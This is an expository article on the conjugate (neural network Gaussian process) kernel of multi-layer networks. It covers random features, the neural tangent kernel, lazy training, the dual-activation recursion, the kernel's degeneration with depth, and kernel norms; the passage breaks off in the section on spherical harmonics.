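# The conjugate kernel and random-feature models of multi-layer neural networks: what they capture and why they lack feature learning

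## Networks, kernels and fixed random layers

The conjugate kernel of a neural network measures the similarity between two inputs and depends on the network's architecture, not on anything it has learned. It is the expected product, over random weights, of a last-hidden-layer neuron's outputs on the two inputs. Some papers call it the dual kernel, others the neural network Gaussian process kernel. Training only the last layer of a very wide network is equivalent to learning with this kernel. Learning with a kernel is a form of linear regression, so theorists can prove things about it that they cannot yet prove about neural networks in general. Random-feature models are the finite-width version, in which the hidden layers keep their random initial weights and only a linear function of their outputs is trained.

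### A network and how it trains

A multi-layer network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function. Write $x$ for the input and set $z^0 = x$. Then

$$z^{l} = \phi(W^{l} z^{l-1}) \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, L, \qquad f(x) = w \cdot z^{L}.$$

The matrices $W^l$ and the vector $w$ hold the weights. The activation $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, and a common choice is the ReLU, $\phi(t) = \max(t, 0)$. Without the activation, the whole network would be a single linear map. Each coordinate of $z^l$ is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width, $n$. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum. The vector $z^L(x)$ holds the network's features for the input $x$, and $w$ is the linear readout. A network with one hidden layer is called a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights.

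Before training, each weight is usually drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance of about one over the number of inputs to the neuron. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) explains that this variance is chosen because, with suitably scaled inputs and activations, it makes the squared output of every neuron average one at any depth.

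Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from those random weights. At each step it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the average loss on the batch with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short distance against the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

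Training is hard to analyze because the loss is not convex as a function of all the weights. It can have many local minima, and in the worst case finding good weights is computationally intractable even for two-layer networks with very few hidden neurons. But if the hidden layers stay fixed and the loss is convex in the prediction, fitting the last layer's weights $w$ is a convex problem with no bad local minima. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017) build their theory on this fact in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*.

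### Kernels, kernel spaces and kernel norms

A kernel is a function $\kappa(x, y)$ of two inputs with one property: for any finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the matrix with entries $\kappa(x_i, x_j)$ is positive semi-definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j \kappa(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$ for all numbers $c_i$. A standard theorem makes this concrete. A function is a kernel exactly when some list of features $\Phi(x)$, possibly infinitely long, satisfies

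$$\kappa(x, y) = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(y).$$

The kernel space is the set of all functions $f(x) = v \cdot \Phi(x)$, where $v$ is a weight vector of finite length. The kernel norm of $f$ is the length of the shortest $v$ that produces it. (The full name of the kernel space is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

Take $\kappa(x, y) = (1 + x \cdot y)^2$ for inputs with two coordinates. Expanding the square gives

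$$1 + 2x_1y_1 + 2x_2y_2 + x_1^2y_1^2 + x_2^2y_2^2 + 2x_1x_2y_1y_2,$$

which is the dot product of two lists of six features:

$$\Phi(x) = (1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2).$$

The kernel space therefore consists of all polynomials of degree at most two. The function $x_1^2$ has norm 1. The function $x_1x_2$ needs a weight of $1/\sqrt2$ on the last feature, so its norm is about 0.71. A cubic such as $x_1^3$ is not in the space because no choice of weights produces it, regardless of the amount of data.

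Knowing that a function lies in a kernel space means little without knowing its norm there, because the norm determines how many examples are needed to guarantee learning it. For a kernel scaled so that $\kappa(x,x) = 1$ and a convex loss whose slope is at most 1, SGD on the kernel's features needs $(M/\epsilon)^2$ examples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best function of norm at most $M$. As Daniely notes, no algorithm can give the same guarantee with fewer, up to a constant factor. By this count, coming within 0.1 of the best function takes 10,000 examples when the norm is at most 10, and a million when it is at most 100.

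A kernel method is linear regression on $\Phi(x)$. In the common version, called kernel ridge regression, one minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(v \cdot \Phi(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \|v\|^2 .$$

Any part of $v$ perpendicular to all the training features $\Phi(x_i)$ leaves the predictions on the training data unchanged and only adds to the penalty. The best $v$ is therefore a combination $\sum_i c_i \Phi(x_i)$, and the fitted function is

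$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \kappa(x_i, x).$$

Kernels are attractive in practice because we can compute them without computing the features. With 1,000 input coordinates, the quadratic kernel has 501,501 features, but computing $\kappa(x, y)$ takes only one dot product, one addition and one squaring. Choosing the kernel still fixes the features before any data arrive, and training only changes their weights.

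### Random features

A kernel method avoids computing features explicitly, but it works with an $N \times N$ matrix of similarities, which has 250 billion entries for half a million examples. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht returned to explicit features but used a small number of random ones. Their method draws nonlinear functions of the input at random, freezes them, and fits a linear model on their outputs.

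For the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2)$ the recipe is to draw a vector $\omega$ from a standard normal distribution and record $\cos(\omega \cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega \cdot x)$. Multiplying these features for two inputs and adding gives

$$\cos(\omega\cdot x)\cos(\omega\cdot y) + \sin(\omega\cdot x)\sin(\omega\cdot y) = \cos(\omega \cdot (x - y)),$$

and the average of the right-hand side over all $\omega$ is exactly the Gaussian kernel. With $D$ independent draws in place of the full average, the chance of missing the kernel's value on a given pair of inputs by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-D\epsilon^2/2)$. About 1,060 draws are enough for an error below 0.1 with 99% confidence, whatever the dimension of the input. Covering all pairs in a bounded region at once takes more draws, in rough proportion to the dimension.

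On the Adult dataset, with 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht reached 14.9% test error in 9 seconds using 500 draws, against 15.1% in 7 minutes for an exact support vector machine, the standard kernel classifier of the time. On the larger Forest Cover dataset, the sinusoids had 11.6% error, against 2.2% for the exact method. A different family of random features, built from randomly shifted grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes, while the exact method took 44 hours. The distribution that the features come from therefore matters a good deal, and the method does not adapt it to the task. Even so, the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) ranks the technique among the most popular ways to speed up kernel methods on large problems.

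The sinusoid model is a two-layer neural network with sinusoidal activations and an untrained first layer. The same reasoning applies to networks with ReLUs and several random layers. The last hidden layer of any randomly initialised network is a set of random features, and the kernel they approximate is the conjugate kernel.

### Two kernels for one network

For a network with wide hidden layers the conjugate kernel is

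$$\kappa(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[z^L_1(x)\, z^L_1(y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\, z^L(x) \cdot z^L(y),$$

where the expectation runs over the random weights and the right-hand side is what a single random network of width $n$ provides. The architecture determines the exact value through a layer-by-layer formula.

A network also has another kernel, and the two are easy to confuse. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked what happens when gradient descent trains all the layers of a very wide network. Near the initial weights $\theta_0$, the output is approximately linear in the change of the weights:

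$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The network linearized around its initial weights $\theta_0$ is also a linear model on fixed features, but its features are the gradients of the output with respect to every weight. Their dot product, $\Theta(x, y) = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(y)$, is the neural tangent kernel. In a finite network, this kernel is random at initialization and generally changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling of the weights, it converges to a non-random kernel as the widths grow and stays constant throughout training. In that limit, the network's output evolves exactly as in gradient descent with that kernel.

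A two-layer network shows how the kernels are related. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, take $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_j b_j\, \phi(a_j \cdot x)$ and split the tangent kernel by layer. At large width it becomes

$$\Theta(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(a \cdot x)\,\phi(a \cdot y)\big] + (x \cdot y)\; \mathbb{E}\big[b^2 \phi'(a \cdot x)\, \phi'(a \cdot y)\big].$$

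The first term, the conjugate kernel, comes from the derivatives with respect to the readout weights $b_j$, and the rest comes from the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights $a_j$. The tangent kernel of a deeper network also splits into the conjugate kernel plus a contribution from the lower layers. In *On the Random Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hu and Huang (2021) describe the conjugate kernel as governing how an infinitely wide network generalises when only its last layer trains, and the tangent kernel as governing how it generalises when every layer trains.

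### Lazy training and feature learning

In the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, every layer can train while the features stay nearly fixed, because many small changes in the hidden neurons together produce a much larger change in the network's output. A few steps of training change each of the $n$ hidden neurons' outputs by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and each readout weight is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. Gradient descent pushes the neurons in directions that agree with their readout weights, so the $n$ products, each of order $1/n$, add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by an amount of order one.

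Chizat and colleagues named this behaviour lazy training and defined it as training in which the weights follow nearly the same path throughout as they would in the linearised model. They also showed that almost any differentiable model, not just a wide neural network, becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the data.

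In one experiment, they trained a two-layer ReLU network to imitate a smaller one with three hidden neurons. In two dimensions, the neurons moved until they lined up with the target's three directions if the initial weights were small, but hardly moved if the initial weights were large. Both runs fitted the training data almost perfectly. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples, the test error grew with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

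The movement of those neurons is feature learning, which Yang and Hu (2020) define precisely in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. A way of scaling a network's weights and learning rate admits feature learning if, for some training run and some input $x$, the coordinates of $z^L(x)$ change by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width grows. For the fully connected networks they study, this happens exactly when the average $\frac1n z^L(x) \cdot z^L(y)$ also changes in the limit for some pair of inputs. At initialisation that average is the conjugate kernel, so a network that learns features ends training with a different kernel. The definition applies only to the infinite-width limit, so a network of finite width can change its features even under a scaling whose limit is lazy.

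People often reuse a trained network by discarding its readout and fitting a new one on its features for a new task. Yang and Hu point out that if training did not change the kernel of those features, the new readout does no better than it would on a random network. They also note that training only the last layer is a special case of the tangent-kernel limit, so the conjugate kernel has the same limitation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) says that a network in this regime "behaves effectively as a fixed feature extractor".

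The conjugate kernel is also relevant to networks in which every layer is trained. Daniely proved that SGD on all layers of a large enough network, with a small enough learning rate and enough steps, does at least as well as the best function of bounded norm in the conjugate kernel space, up to a small error. This gives a lower bound on the trained network's performance, but the early evidence on how far real networks exceed it is mixed. Daniely cites experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which functions from the conjugate kernel space came close to trained convolutional networks. Also on CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues got 89.7% test accuracy from a wide convolutional network trained normally and 61.7% from its lazy counterpart. However, their comparison involves the tangent kernel rather than the conjugate kernel, and the lazy network reached only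 61.0% accuracy on its own training images, so much of the gap may come from slow optimisation rather than from the fixed features. Neither result settles how much of a trained multi-layer network a kernel fixed at initialisation can explain.

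## How a random network defines the conjugate kernel

A short recursion computes the conjugate kernel layer by layer, from the inputs to the last hidden layer. Daniely and colleagues present it for a broad family of architectures that includes fully connected and convolutional networks.

### Skeletons and their realisations

Their construction separates the shape of a network from its width. The shape is a computation skeleton, a graph without cycles that leads from input nodes to a single output node, with an activation function at every node except the inputs. The skeleton specifies which parts of the computation feed into which others, but not the weights or widths. The skeleton of a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers is a row of input nodes followed by a chain of $L$ more nodes. In the skeleton of a convolutional network, a layer has many nodes, each connected to a few neighbouring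 nodes in the layer below.

Each input is a list of coordinates $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(p)}$, each a unit vector. Most data fit this format after a little recoding. A yes-or-no feature becomes $+1$ or $-1$, and a choice among ten categories becomes one of the ten standard basis vectors. A pixel brightness $t$ between $-1$ and $1$ becomes the point $(\sin(\pi t/2), \cos(\pi t/2))$ on the unit circle. Because the coordinates are unit vectors, every input has similarity one to itself.

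A realisation of a skeleton is a network of width $n$ in which $n$ neurons replace each internal node and share its activation. Wherever the skeleton has an arrow from one node to another, every neuron of the first connects to every neuron of the second. A linear readout is added on top of the output node's neurons. In a convolutional layer, $n$ is the number of channels. One skeleton therefore corresponds to a family of networks of different widths and to a single kernel.

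### Scaling the random weights

The activation $\sigma$ is normalised so that $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)^2] = 1$ when $X$ is a standard normal variable. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which halves the mean square from $1$ to $\tfrac12$, so its normalised version is $\sqrt2 \max(t, 0)$. Keeping the plain ReLU and doubling the variance of the weights that follow it has the same effect.

Suppose a node $v$ has $m$ incoming nodes. Each neuron at $v$ gets independent normal weights with mean zero and variance $(1-\beta)/(mn)$ on connections from other neurons, or $(1-\beta)/m$ on connections from the entries of an input coordinate. The neuron also gets a normal bias with variance $\beta$. The parameter $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the neuron's randomness comes from the bias, which is the same for every input.

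To see what these variances achieve, take one neuron at $v$ and let $s(x)$ be the sum it receives before applying its activation. Hold the layers below fixed for the moment. Then $s(x)$ and $s(y)$ are sums of the same independent normal variables with different coefficients, so they are jointly normal. If all the incoming nodes $u$ are internal, and $z_{u,j}$ is the output of the $j$-th neuron at $u$, their covariance is

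$$\mathbb{E}[s(x)\,s(y)] = \beta + \frac{1-\beta}{m} \sum_{u} \Big( \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{u,j}(x)\, z_{u,j}(y) \Big).$$

The bracket is the average product of the outputs at node $u$. As $n$ grows, it converges to a fixed number, the kernel $\kappa_u(x,y)$ of that node. For an input node, the bracket is the dot product $x^{(u)} \cdot y^{(u)}$. When $x = y$, all these terms equal one, so $s(x)$ has variance $\beta + (1-\beta) = 1$ at every neuron.

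### The dual activation and the recursion

In the wide limit, then, a neuron receives two standard normal variables on the inputs $x$ and $y$, and all that remains of $x$ and $y$ is the correlation between them. The dual activation turns that correlation into the similarity of the neuron's outputs:

$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)\,\sigma(Y)], \qquad X, Y \text{ standard normal with correlation } \rho.$$

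Daniely calls the same function the conjugate activation. Putting it together with the covariance above gives the recursion. At an input node, $\kappa_u(x, y) = x^{(u)} \cdot y^{(u)}$. At every other node,

$$\kappa_v(x,y) = \hat\sigma_v\Big( (1-\beta)\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{u} \kappa_u(x,y) + \beta \Big).$$

Each step averages the incoming kernels, mixes in the bias and applies the dual activation. The value at the output node is the conjugate kernel, which a finite-width network only approximates.

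Several common activations have simple duals:

| Normalised activation $\sigma(t)$ | Dual activation $\hat\sigma(\rho)$ |
|---|---|
| identity, $t$ | $\rho$ |
| quadratic, $(t^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | $\rho^2$ |
| step, $\sqrt2$ for $t>0$, otherwise 0 | $(\pi - \arccos\rho)/\pi$ |
| ReLU, $\sqrt2\max(t,0)$ | $[\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi-\arccos\rho)\rho]/\pi$ |
| exponential, $e^{t-1}$ | $e^{\rho-1}$ |

For unit vectors $x$ and $y$ with $\rho = x \cdot y$, the last entry equals the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2)$, which Rahimi and Recht approximated with random sinusoids. Networks with quite different activations can therefore have the same conjugate kernel.

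### Deriving the ReLU's dual

One of the two facts behind the ReLU formula is the dual of the step function, the ReLU's derivative. Let $X = w \cdot a$ and $Y = w \cdot b$, where $w$ is a standard normal vector in the plane and $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors at an angle $\theta = \arccos \rho$. The product of the two step outputs is 2 when $X$ and $Y$ are both positive and 0 otherwise. All directions of $w$ are equally likely, and those that make both positive form a wedge of angle $\pi - \theta$ out of the full $2\pi$. The average product is therefore $2(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi) = (\pi - \arccos\rho)/\pi$.

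The other fact is that the dual of an activation's derivative is the derivative of its dual. This comes from the Hermite polynomials $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, for which $\mathbb{E}[h_i(X)h_j(Y)]$ equals $\rho^i$ when $i = j$ and zero otherwise. If $\sigma = \sum_i a_i h_i$, then

$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \sum_i a_i^2\, \rho^i.$$

Since $h_i' = \sqrt{i}\, h_{i-1}$, the dual of $\sigma'$ is $\sum_i i\, a_i^2 \rho^{i-1}$, which is exactly $\hat\sigma'(\rho)$.

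So the ReLU's dual is the integral of the step function's dual, and only the starting value is missing. At $\rho = 0$, $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and $\hat\sigma(0)$ is the square of the ReLU's average output. That average is $1/\sqrt\pi$, which gives

$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \frac1\pi + \int_0^\rho \frac{\pi - \arccos t}{\pi}\, dt = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}.$$

Daniely and colleagues take the same route, except that they compute the step function's dual from its Hermite coefficients.

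### Orthogonal inputs in a deep network

Take a fully connected ReLU network without biases and two orthogonal inputs, such as two strings of $+1$s and $-1$s that agree in exactly half their positions. Their similarity at the input is 0. Applying the formula once per layer gives

$$0,\quad 0.318,\quad 0.494,\quad 0.605,\quad 0.681.$$

The first rise happens because ReLU outputs are never negative. On the two inputs, a first-layer neuron receives independent sums, but its outputs both average 0.564, so their product averages 0.318. From then on the inputs to each layer are already correlated, and every further layer adds to the correlation. Indeed

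$$\hat\sigma(\rho) - \rho = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \rho\arccos\rho}{\pi},$$

which is positive for every $\rho$ below 1. The similarity reaches about 0.872 after ten layers and 0.996 after a hundred.

The kernel of a very deep network degenerates because this happens to every pair of distinct inputs. A second pair whose similarity at the input is already 0.494 follows the same sequence as the orthogonal pair, always two layers ahead. The similarities of the two pairs differ by 0.494 at the input but by only about 0.0001 after a hundred layers, so a learning method that relies on the kernel can hardly tell a related pair from an unrelated one.

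Biases make the kernel value approach 1 faster because they add the same random number to a neuron's sum on every input. With $\beta = 0.1$, the orthogonal pair reaches 0.370 after one layer and 0.565 after two. The slope of the ReLU's dual never exceeds 1, so each layer multiplies the gap below 1 by at most $1-\beta$. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, whereas without biases it shrinks roughly as the inverse square of depth.

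Daniely and colleagues proved a similar result for any normalised activation other than $t$ and $-t$. As fully connected layers with the same activation are stacked, the kernel tends to a single constant for all pairs with $-1 < \rho < 1$. This follows from the Hermite formula, which gives the dual as a power series with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, its graph therefore curves upwards and ends at $(1,1)$, so it can meet the diagonal at most once before that point. If its slope at $\rho = 1$ is at most 1, as for the ReLU, it stays above the diagonal and all similarities tend to 1. If the slope is greater than 1, it meets the diagonal at a smaller $\rho$, and the similarities converge to that value. With the quadratic activation, for example, each layer squares the correlation, which therefore tends to 0.

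The constant depends on the activation and on the variances of the weights and biases. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, describe two regimes for the tanh activation. With depth, different inputs become more alike if the biases dominate, while even similar inputs become less alike if the weights dominate. The kernel approaches its limit exponentially fast in both regimes, but much more slowly on the boundary between them. Only the difference between the kernel and its limit carries information about the data, and far from the boundary this difference eventually drops below the computer's numerical precision. In their image-classification experiments, accuracy then fell towards chance. Near the boundary, accuracy did not collapse in this way even at great depth, and the best tanh kernel they found for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had 50 layers.

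Any fully connected network, however deep, has the same conjugate kernel as some network with one hidden layer, because one can merge its layers two at a time. Daniely and colleagues point out that replacing two consecutive fully connected layers, with duals $\hat\sigma_1$ and $\hat\sigma_2$, by a single layer with dual $\hat\sigma_2(\hat\sigma_1(\rho))$ leaves the kernel unchanged. An activation with this dual always exists, because every power series with non-negative coefficients and a finite sum is the dual of some activation.

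### How the architecture enters

The skeleton affects the kernel through the averages, that is, through which similarities the recursion combines before it applies a dual activation. Take inputs with four coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and compare $x = (1,1,1,1)$ with

$$y = (1,1,-1,-1) \quad\text{and}\quad y' = (1,-1,1,-1).$$

Both $y$ and $y'$ agree with $x$ in two of four places, which are adjacent in $y$ but not in $y'$.

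A fully connected skeleton averages over all the coordinates at the first node. The average is 0 for both pairs, so a network with two ReLU layers gives both a similarity of 0.494, as it would for any other arrangement of two agreements and two disagreements. Reordering the coordinates of all inputs in the same way never changes a fully connected kernel, so for images the kernel does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

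Suppose the first layer is instead convolutional, with three nodes whose inputs are coordinates 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. For $x$ and $y$ the averages in these windows are 1, 0 and $-1$. The ReLU's dual turns them into 1, 0.318 and 0, whose mean is 0.439, and the output node turns that into 0.569. For $x$ and $y'$ every window averages 0, and the result is 0.494 as before. The convolutional kernel is thus larger for two inputs when the coordinates on which they agree are adjacent. This favours functions that depend on neighbouring coordinates by giving them a smaller norm in the kernel space.

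For simplicity, the realisation gives every window its own weights, while convolutional networks in practice reuse the same weights at every position. Daniely and colleagues say that extending their results to shared weights is straightforward.

### The random network as a Gaussian process

The kernel describes both the neurons of the last hidden layer and the function that the whole random network computes. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. Its mean and covariance kernel determine it completely.

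The network's output is $f(x) = w \cdot z^L(x)$, where the readout weights $w$ are normal with variance $1/n$. If the hidden weights are fixed, the values of $f$ at any inputs are jointly normal with mean zero, and the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ is $\frac1n z^L(x) \cdot z^L(y)$. In a finite network this covariance is random because the hidden weights are random, but it converges to $\kappa(x,y)$ as the width grows. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the conjugate kernel, which is why the kernel is also called the neural network Gaussian process kernel.

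The result matters most for Bayesian learning, which treats the random weights as a prior. Instead of searching for one good setting of the weights, a Bayesian method weighs every setting by how well it explains the training data and averages their predictions. For a finite network, that average has no simple formula. For a Gaussian process it has one. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input $x_*$, $t$ the vector of training labels, and $\lambda$ the variance of the noise in the labels. The prediction at $x_*$ is normal with

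$$\text{mean } k_*^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1} t, \qquad \text{variance } \kappa(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The posterior mean equals the function that kernel ridge regression fits with penalty $\lambda$. Bayesian inference over all the weights of an infinitely wide network therefore reduces to regression with the conjugate kernel.

With a single noise-free training example $x_1$ labelled $t$, the predicted mean at $x_*$ is $\kappa(x_1, x_*)\,t$. If $x_*$ is orthogonal to $x_1$, the mean is $0.318\,t$ and the variance is 0.899 with one ReLU layer. With a hundred layers, the mean is $0.996\,t$ and the variance is 0.007. Under this degenerate kernel, the function is almost certainly close to constant.

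The labels appear in these formulas only in the vector $t$, so the kernel stays fixed even though the Bayesian method accounts for every weight in every layer. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) call this a possible drawback because it implies that the model lacks a hierarchical representation. Networks with several outputs show the same limitation. Lee and colleagues note that the outputs become independent in the limit, even though they share hidden neurons. If the noise in their labels is also independent, examples of one task do not affect predictions for another.

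### From one hidden layer to many

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, found the Gaussian process limit for networks with one hidden layer. The output is a sum of independent and identically distributed terms, one per hidden neuron, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. The random functions can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the activation and the prior on the first-layer weights. For networks with several hidden layers, Neal thought the most interesting choice was a mixture of Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors.

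Neal's argument showed that the limit exists but did not give the covariance function. *Computing with Infinite Networks* (Williams, 1996) derived it for sigmoidal and Gaussian activations. With an explicit covariance, predictions from an infinite network take time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples. Williams noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

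Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, extended the kernel to the ReLU and to many layers. They found closed formulas for the step function, the ReLU and some of its powers, and applied them repeatedly to imitate deep networks. On several problems, support vector machines with these kernels beat earlier results from Gaussian kernels and from deep belief networks, a leading kind of deep network at the time. Their recursion is correct, but Matthews and colleagues found a mistake in the argument for it. Cho and Saul justified stacking by applying the kernel's feature map to its own output, $\Phi(\Phi(x))$, which is generally undefined because $\Phi$ takes a finite list of numbers and may return an infinite one. The argument given above does justify the recursion, since there each layer receives normal variables and the layer below determines their covariance.

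The central limit theorem does not directly show that the variables in a deep network become normal, because neurons in the second hidden layer all receive the same random outputs from the first and so are not independent at finite width. The main argument of Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by making the first layer infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Matthews and colleagues proved the result for layers that grow together, at any rates, as long as every width keeps increasing. Their theorem requires a continuous activation that grows at most linearly, as the ReLU and the usual sigmoids do. Some condition of this kind is necessary because there are activations that turn a normal variable into one with no mean. The number of layers must also stay fixed. Hu and Huang showed that if depth grows in proportion to width, the similarity of an input to itself remains random however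 large the network becomes.

Daniely and colleagues had already bounded the gap between a finite network's average products and the kernel. The theorem of Matthews and colleagues covers the full distribution of the network's outputs, which Bayesian inference needs. To test how well the infinite limit describes small networks, they compared Gaussian processes with Bayesian networks that had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, using a slow but accurate sampling method for the networks. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On one of these five, which had 100 examples, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores and the Gaussian process took a few seconds. On the sixth dataset, measurements of the drag on yacht hulls, the finite network predicted clearly better than the Gaussian process. This dataset had six input variables, more than any of the others.

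## Which functions the conjugate kernel favours

For a fully connected network, the power series of the dual activation gives the kernel norms of many functions almost directly. These norms are small for smooth functions and low-degree polynomials, and grow quickly with degree when the input has many coordinates. Extra ReLU layers hardly change this pattern, but convolutional layers do.

### Reading norms off the power series

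Take a network with one ReLU layer, no biases and inputs on the unit sphere. Its dual activation has the power series

$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \frac1\pi + \frac{\rho}{2} + \frac{\rho^2}{2\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{24\pi} + \frac{\rho^6}{80\pi} + \dots$$

We write $b_k$ for the coefficient of $\rho^k$. The power $(x \cdot y)^k$ is the dot product of the list of all products of $k$ coordinates of $x$ with the same list for $y$. The kernel's features are therefore these products, with each product of $k$ coordinates multiplied by $\sqrt{b_k}$.

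For a unit vector $u$, the function $(u \cdot x)^k$ is a power of the projection of $x$ onto $u$. It equals the dot product of the $k$-th list for $x$ with the $k$-th list for $u$. The list for $u$ has length 1, and the weight vector divides it by $\sqrt{b_k}$ to cancel that factor in the features, so the function's norm is at most $1/\sqrt{b_k}$. This bound is about 1.4 for the projection itself, 2.5 for its square and 8.7 for its fourth power. The norm can be smaller because the squared coordinates of $x$ sum to 1 on the sphere, so the same function can have several weight vectors, some of them shorter.

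The series has no odd powers above the first. The ReLU is the sum of $t/2$ and $|t|/2$, so its odd part is linear and everything else in it is even. The kernel space of a single ReLU layer therefore contains only even functions plus linear ones, and $(u \cdot x)^3$ is not among them. A bias brings the odd powers back, because it replaces $\rho$ by $(1-\beta)\rho + \beta$, and expanding $(0.9\rho + 0.1)^4$, for example, produces a cubic term. A second ReLU layer has a similar effect, because the constant $1/\pi$ in the first layer's dual acts on the second layer much as a bias would. Working out the coefficients gives these upper bounds on the norms:

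| Function | One ReLU layer | One ReLU layer, $\beta = 0.1$ | Two ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u \cdot x$ | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| $(u \cdot x)^2$ | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.69 |
| $(u \cdot x)^3$ | not in the space | 16.0 | 5.85 |
| $(u \cdot x)^4$ | 8.68 | 10.5 | 7.93 |

Daniely and colleagues extend the rule to any skeleton. If $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are functions in the kernel space of a node's averaged inputs, their product has norm at most $\|g_1\| \cdots \|g_k\| / \sqrt{b_k}$ in the node's own kernel space. So a deep network's kernel space is built from sums of products of simpler functions, and each multiplication adds to the norm. For the ReLU, the constant, linear and quadratic terms make up 97.7% of the sum of the coefficients $b_k$.

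### Why high degrees are expensive in high dimension

The fourth power has a norm of only 8.7, but its values are also small on typical inputs. With 100 input coordinates, the projection of a typical unit vector onto $u$ is only about 0.1, and its fourth power is about 0.0001. Comparing functions of equal size is fairer. Take inputs with $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and divide them by $\sqrt d$ to give them unit length. The product of $k$ different coordinates, taken before this division, is always $+1$ or $-1$, and as a function it has norm about $d^{k/2}/\sqrt{k!\,b_k}$.

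With $d = 100$ and one ReLU layer, a single coordinate has norm 14, a product of two coordinates has norm 177, and a product of four has norm about 17,000. By the $(M/\epsilon)^2$ rule, guaranteeing an error within 0.1 of the best takes 20,000 examples for the single coordinate, 3 million for the product of two, and 30 billion for the product of four.

No other activation avoids this growth. The value $\kappa(x,x) = 1$ is a sum of non-negative contributions, one from each product of coordinates, and a product with norm $M$ contributes $1/M^2$. A fully connected kernel does not depend on the order of the coordinates, so all $\binom{d}{k}$ products of $k$ coordinates have the same norm. Their contributions cannot add up to more than 1, so that norm is at least $\sqrt{\binom{d}{k}}$. For products of four coordinates out of 100, the norm is at least 1,980. Daniely and colleagues state this result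 with a norm limit slightly above $d$. For large $d$, products of one or two coordinates can fall within the limit, but products of three or more exceed it whatever the activation.

These results concern norms, and a function with a large norm might still be easy to approximate. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, give a sharper result for inputs distributed uniformly over the $2^d$ sign patterns. If the number of examples is well above $d^s$ but well below $d^{s+1}$, kernel ridge regression learns only the best approximation of degree $s$ to the target. The theorem holds for large $d$ and requires that the relevant coefficients of the kernel do not vanish.

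### Frequencies on the sphere

For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, there is an exact formula for the norm, which splits a function by frequency. On a circle, the components are the familiar waves $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$. In higher dimensions their place is taken by the spherical harmonics of degree $k$, which are polynomials of degree $k$ that are orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. Suppose we average a function against the kernel, replacing $f(x)$ by $\mathbb{E}_y[\kappa(x,y) f(y)]$. Because a fully connected kernel depends only on the angle between $x$ and $y$, this multiplies every harmonic of degree $k$ by the same number, the eigenvalue $\mu_k$. If $f_k$ is the degree-$k$ part of $f$, then

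$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)^2]}{\mu_k}.$$

A small eigenvalue makes its frequency expensive, and a zero eigenvalue excludes it.

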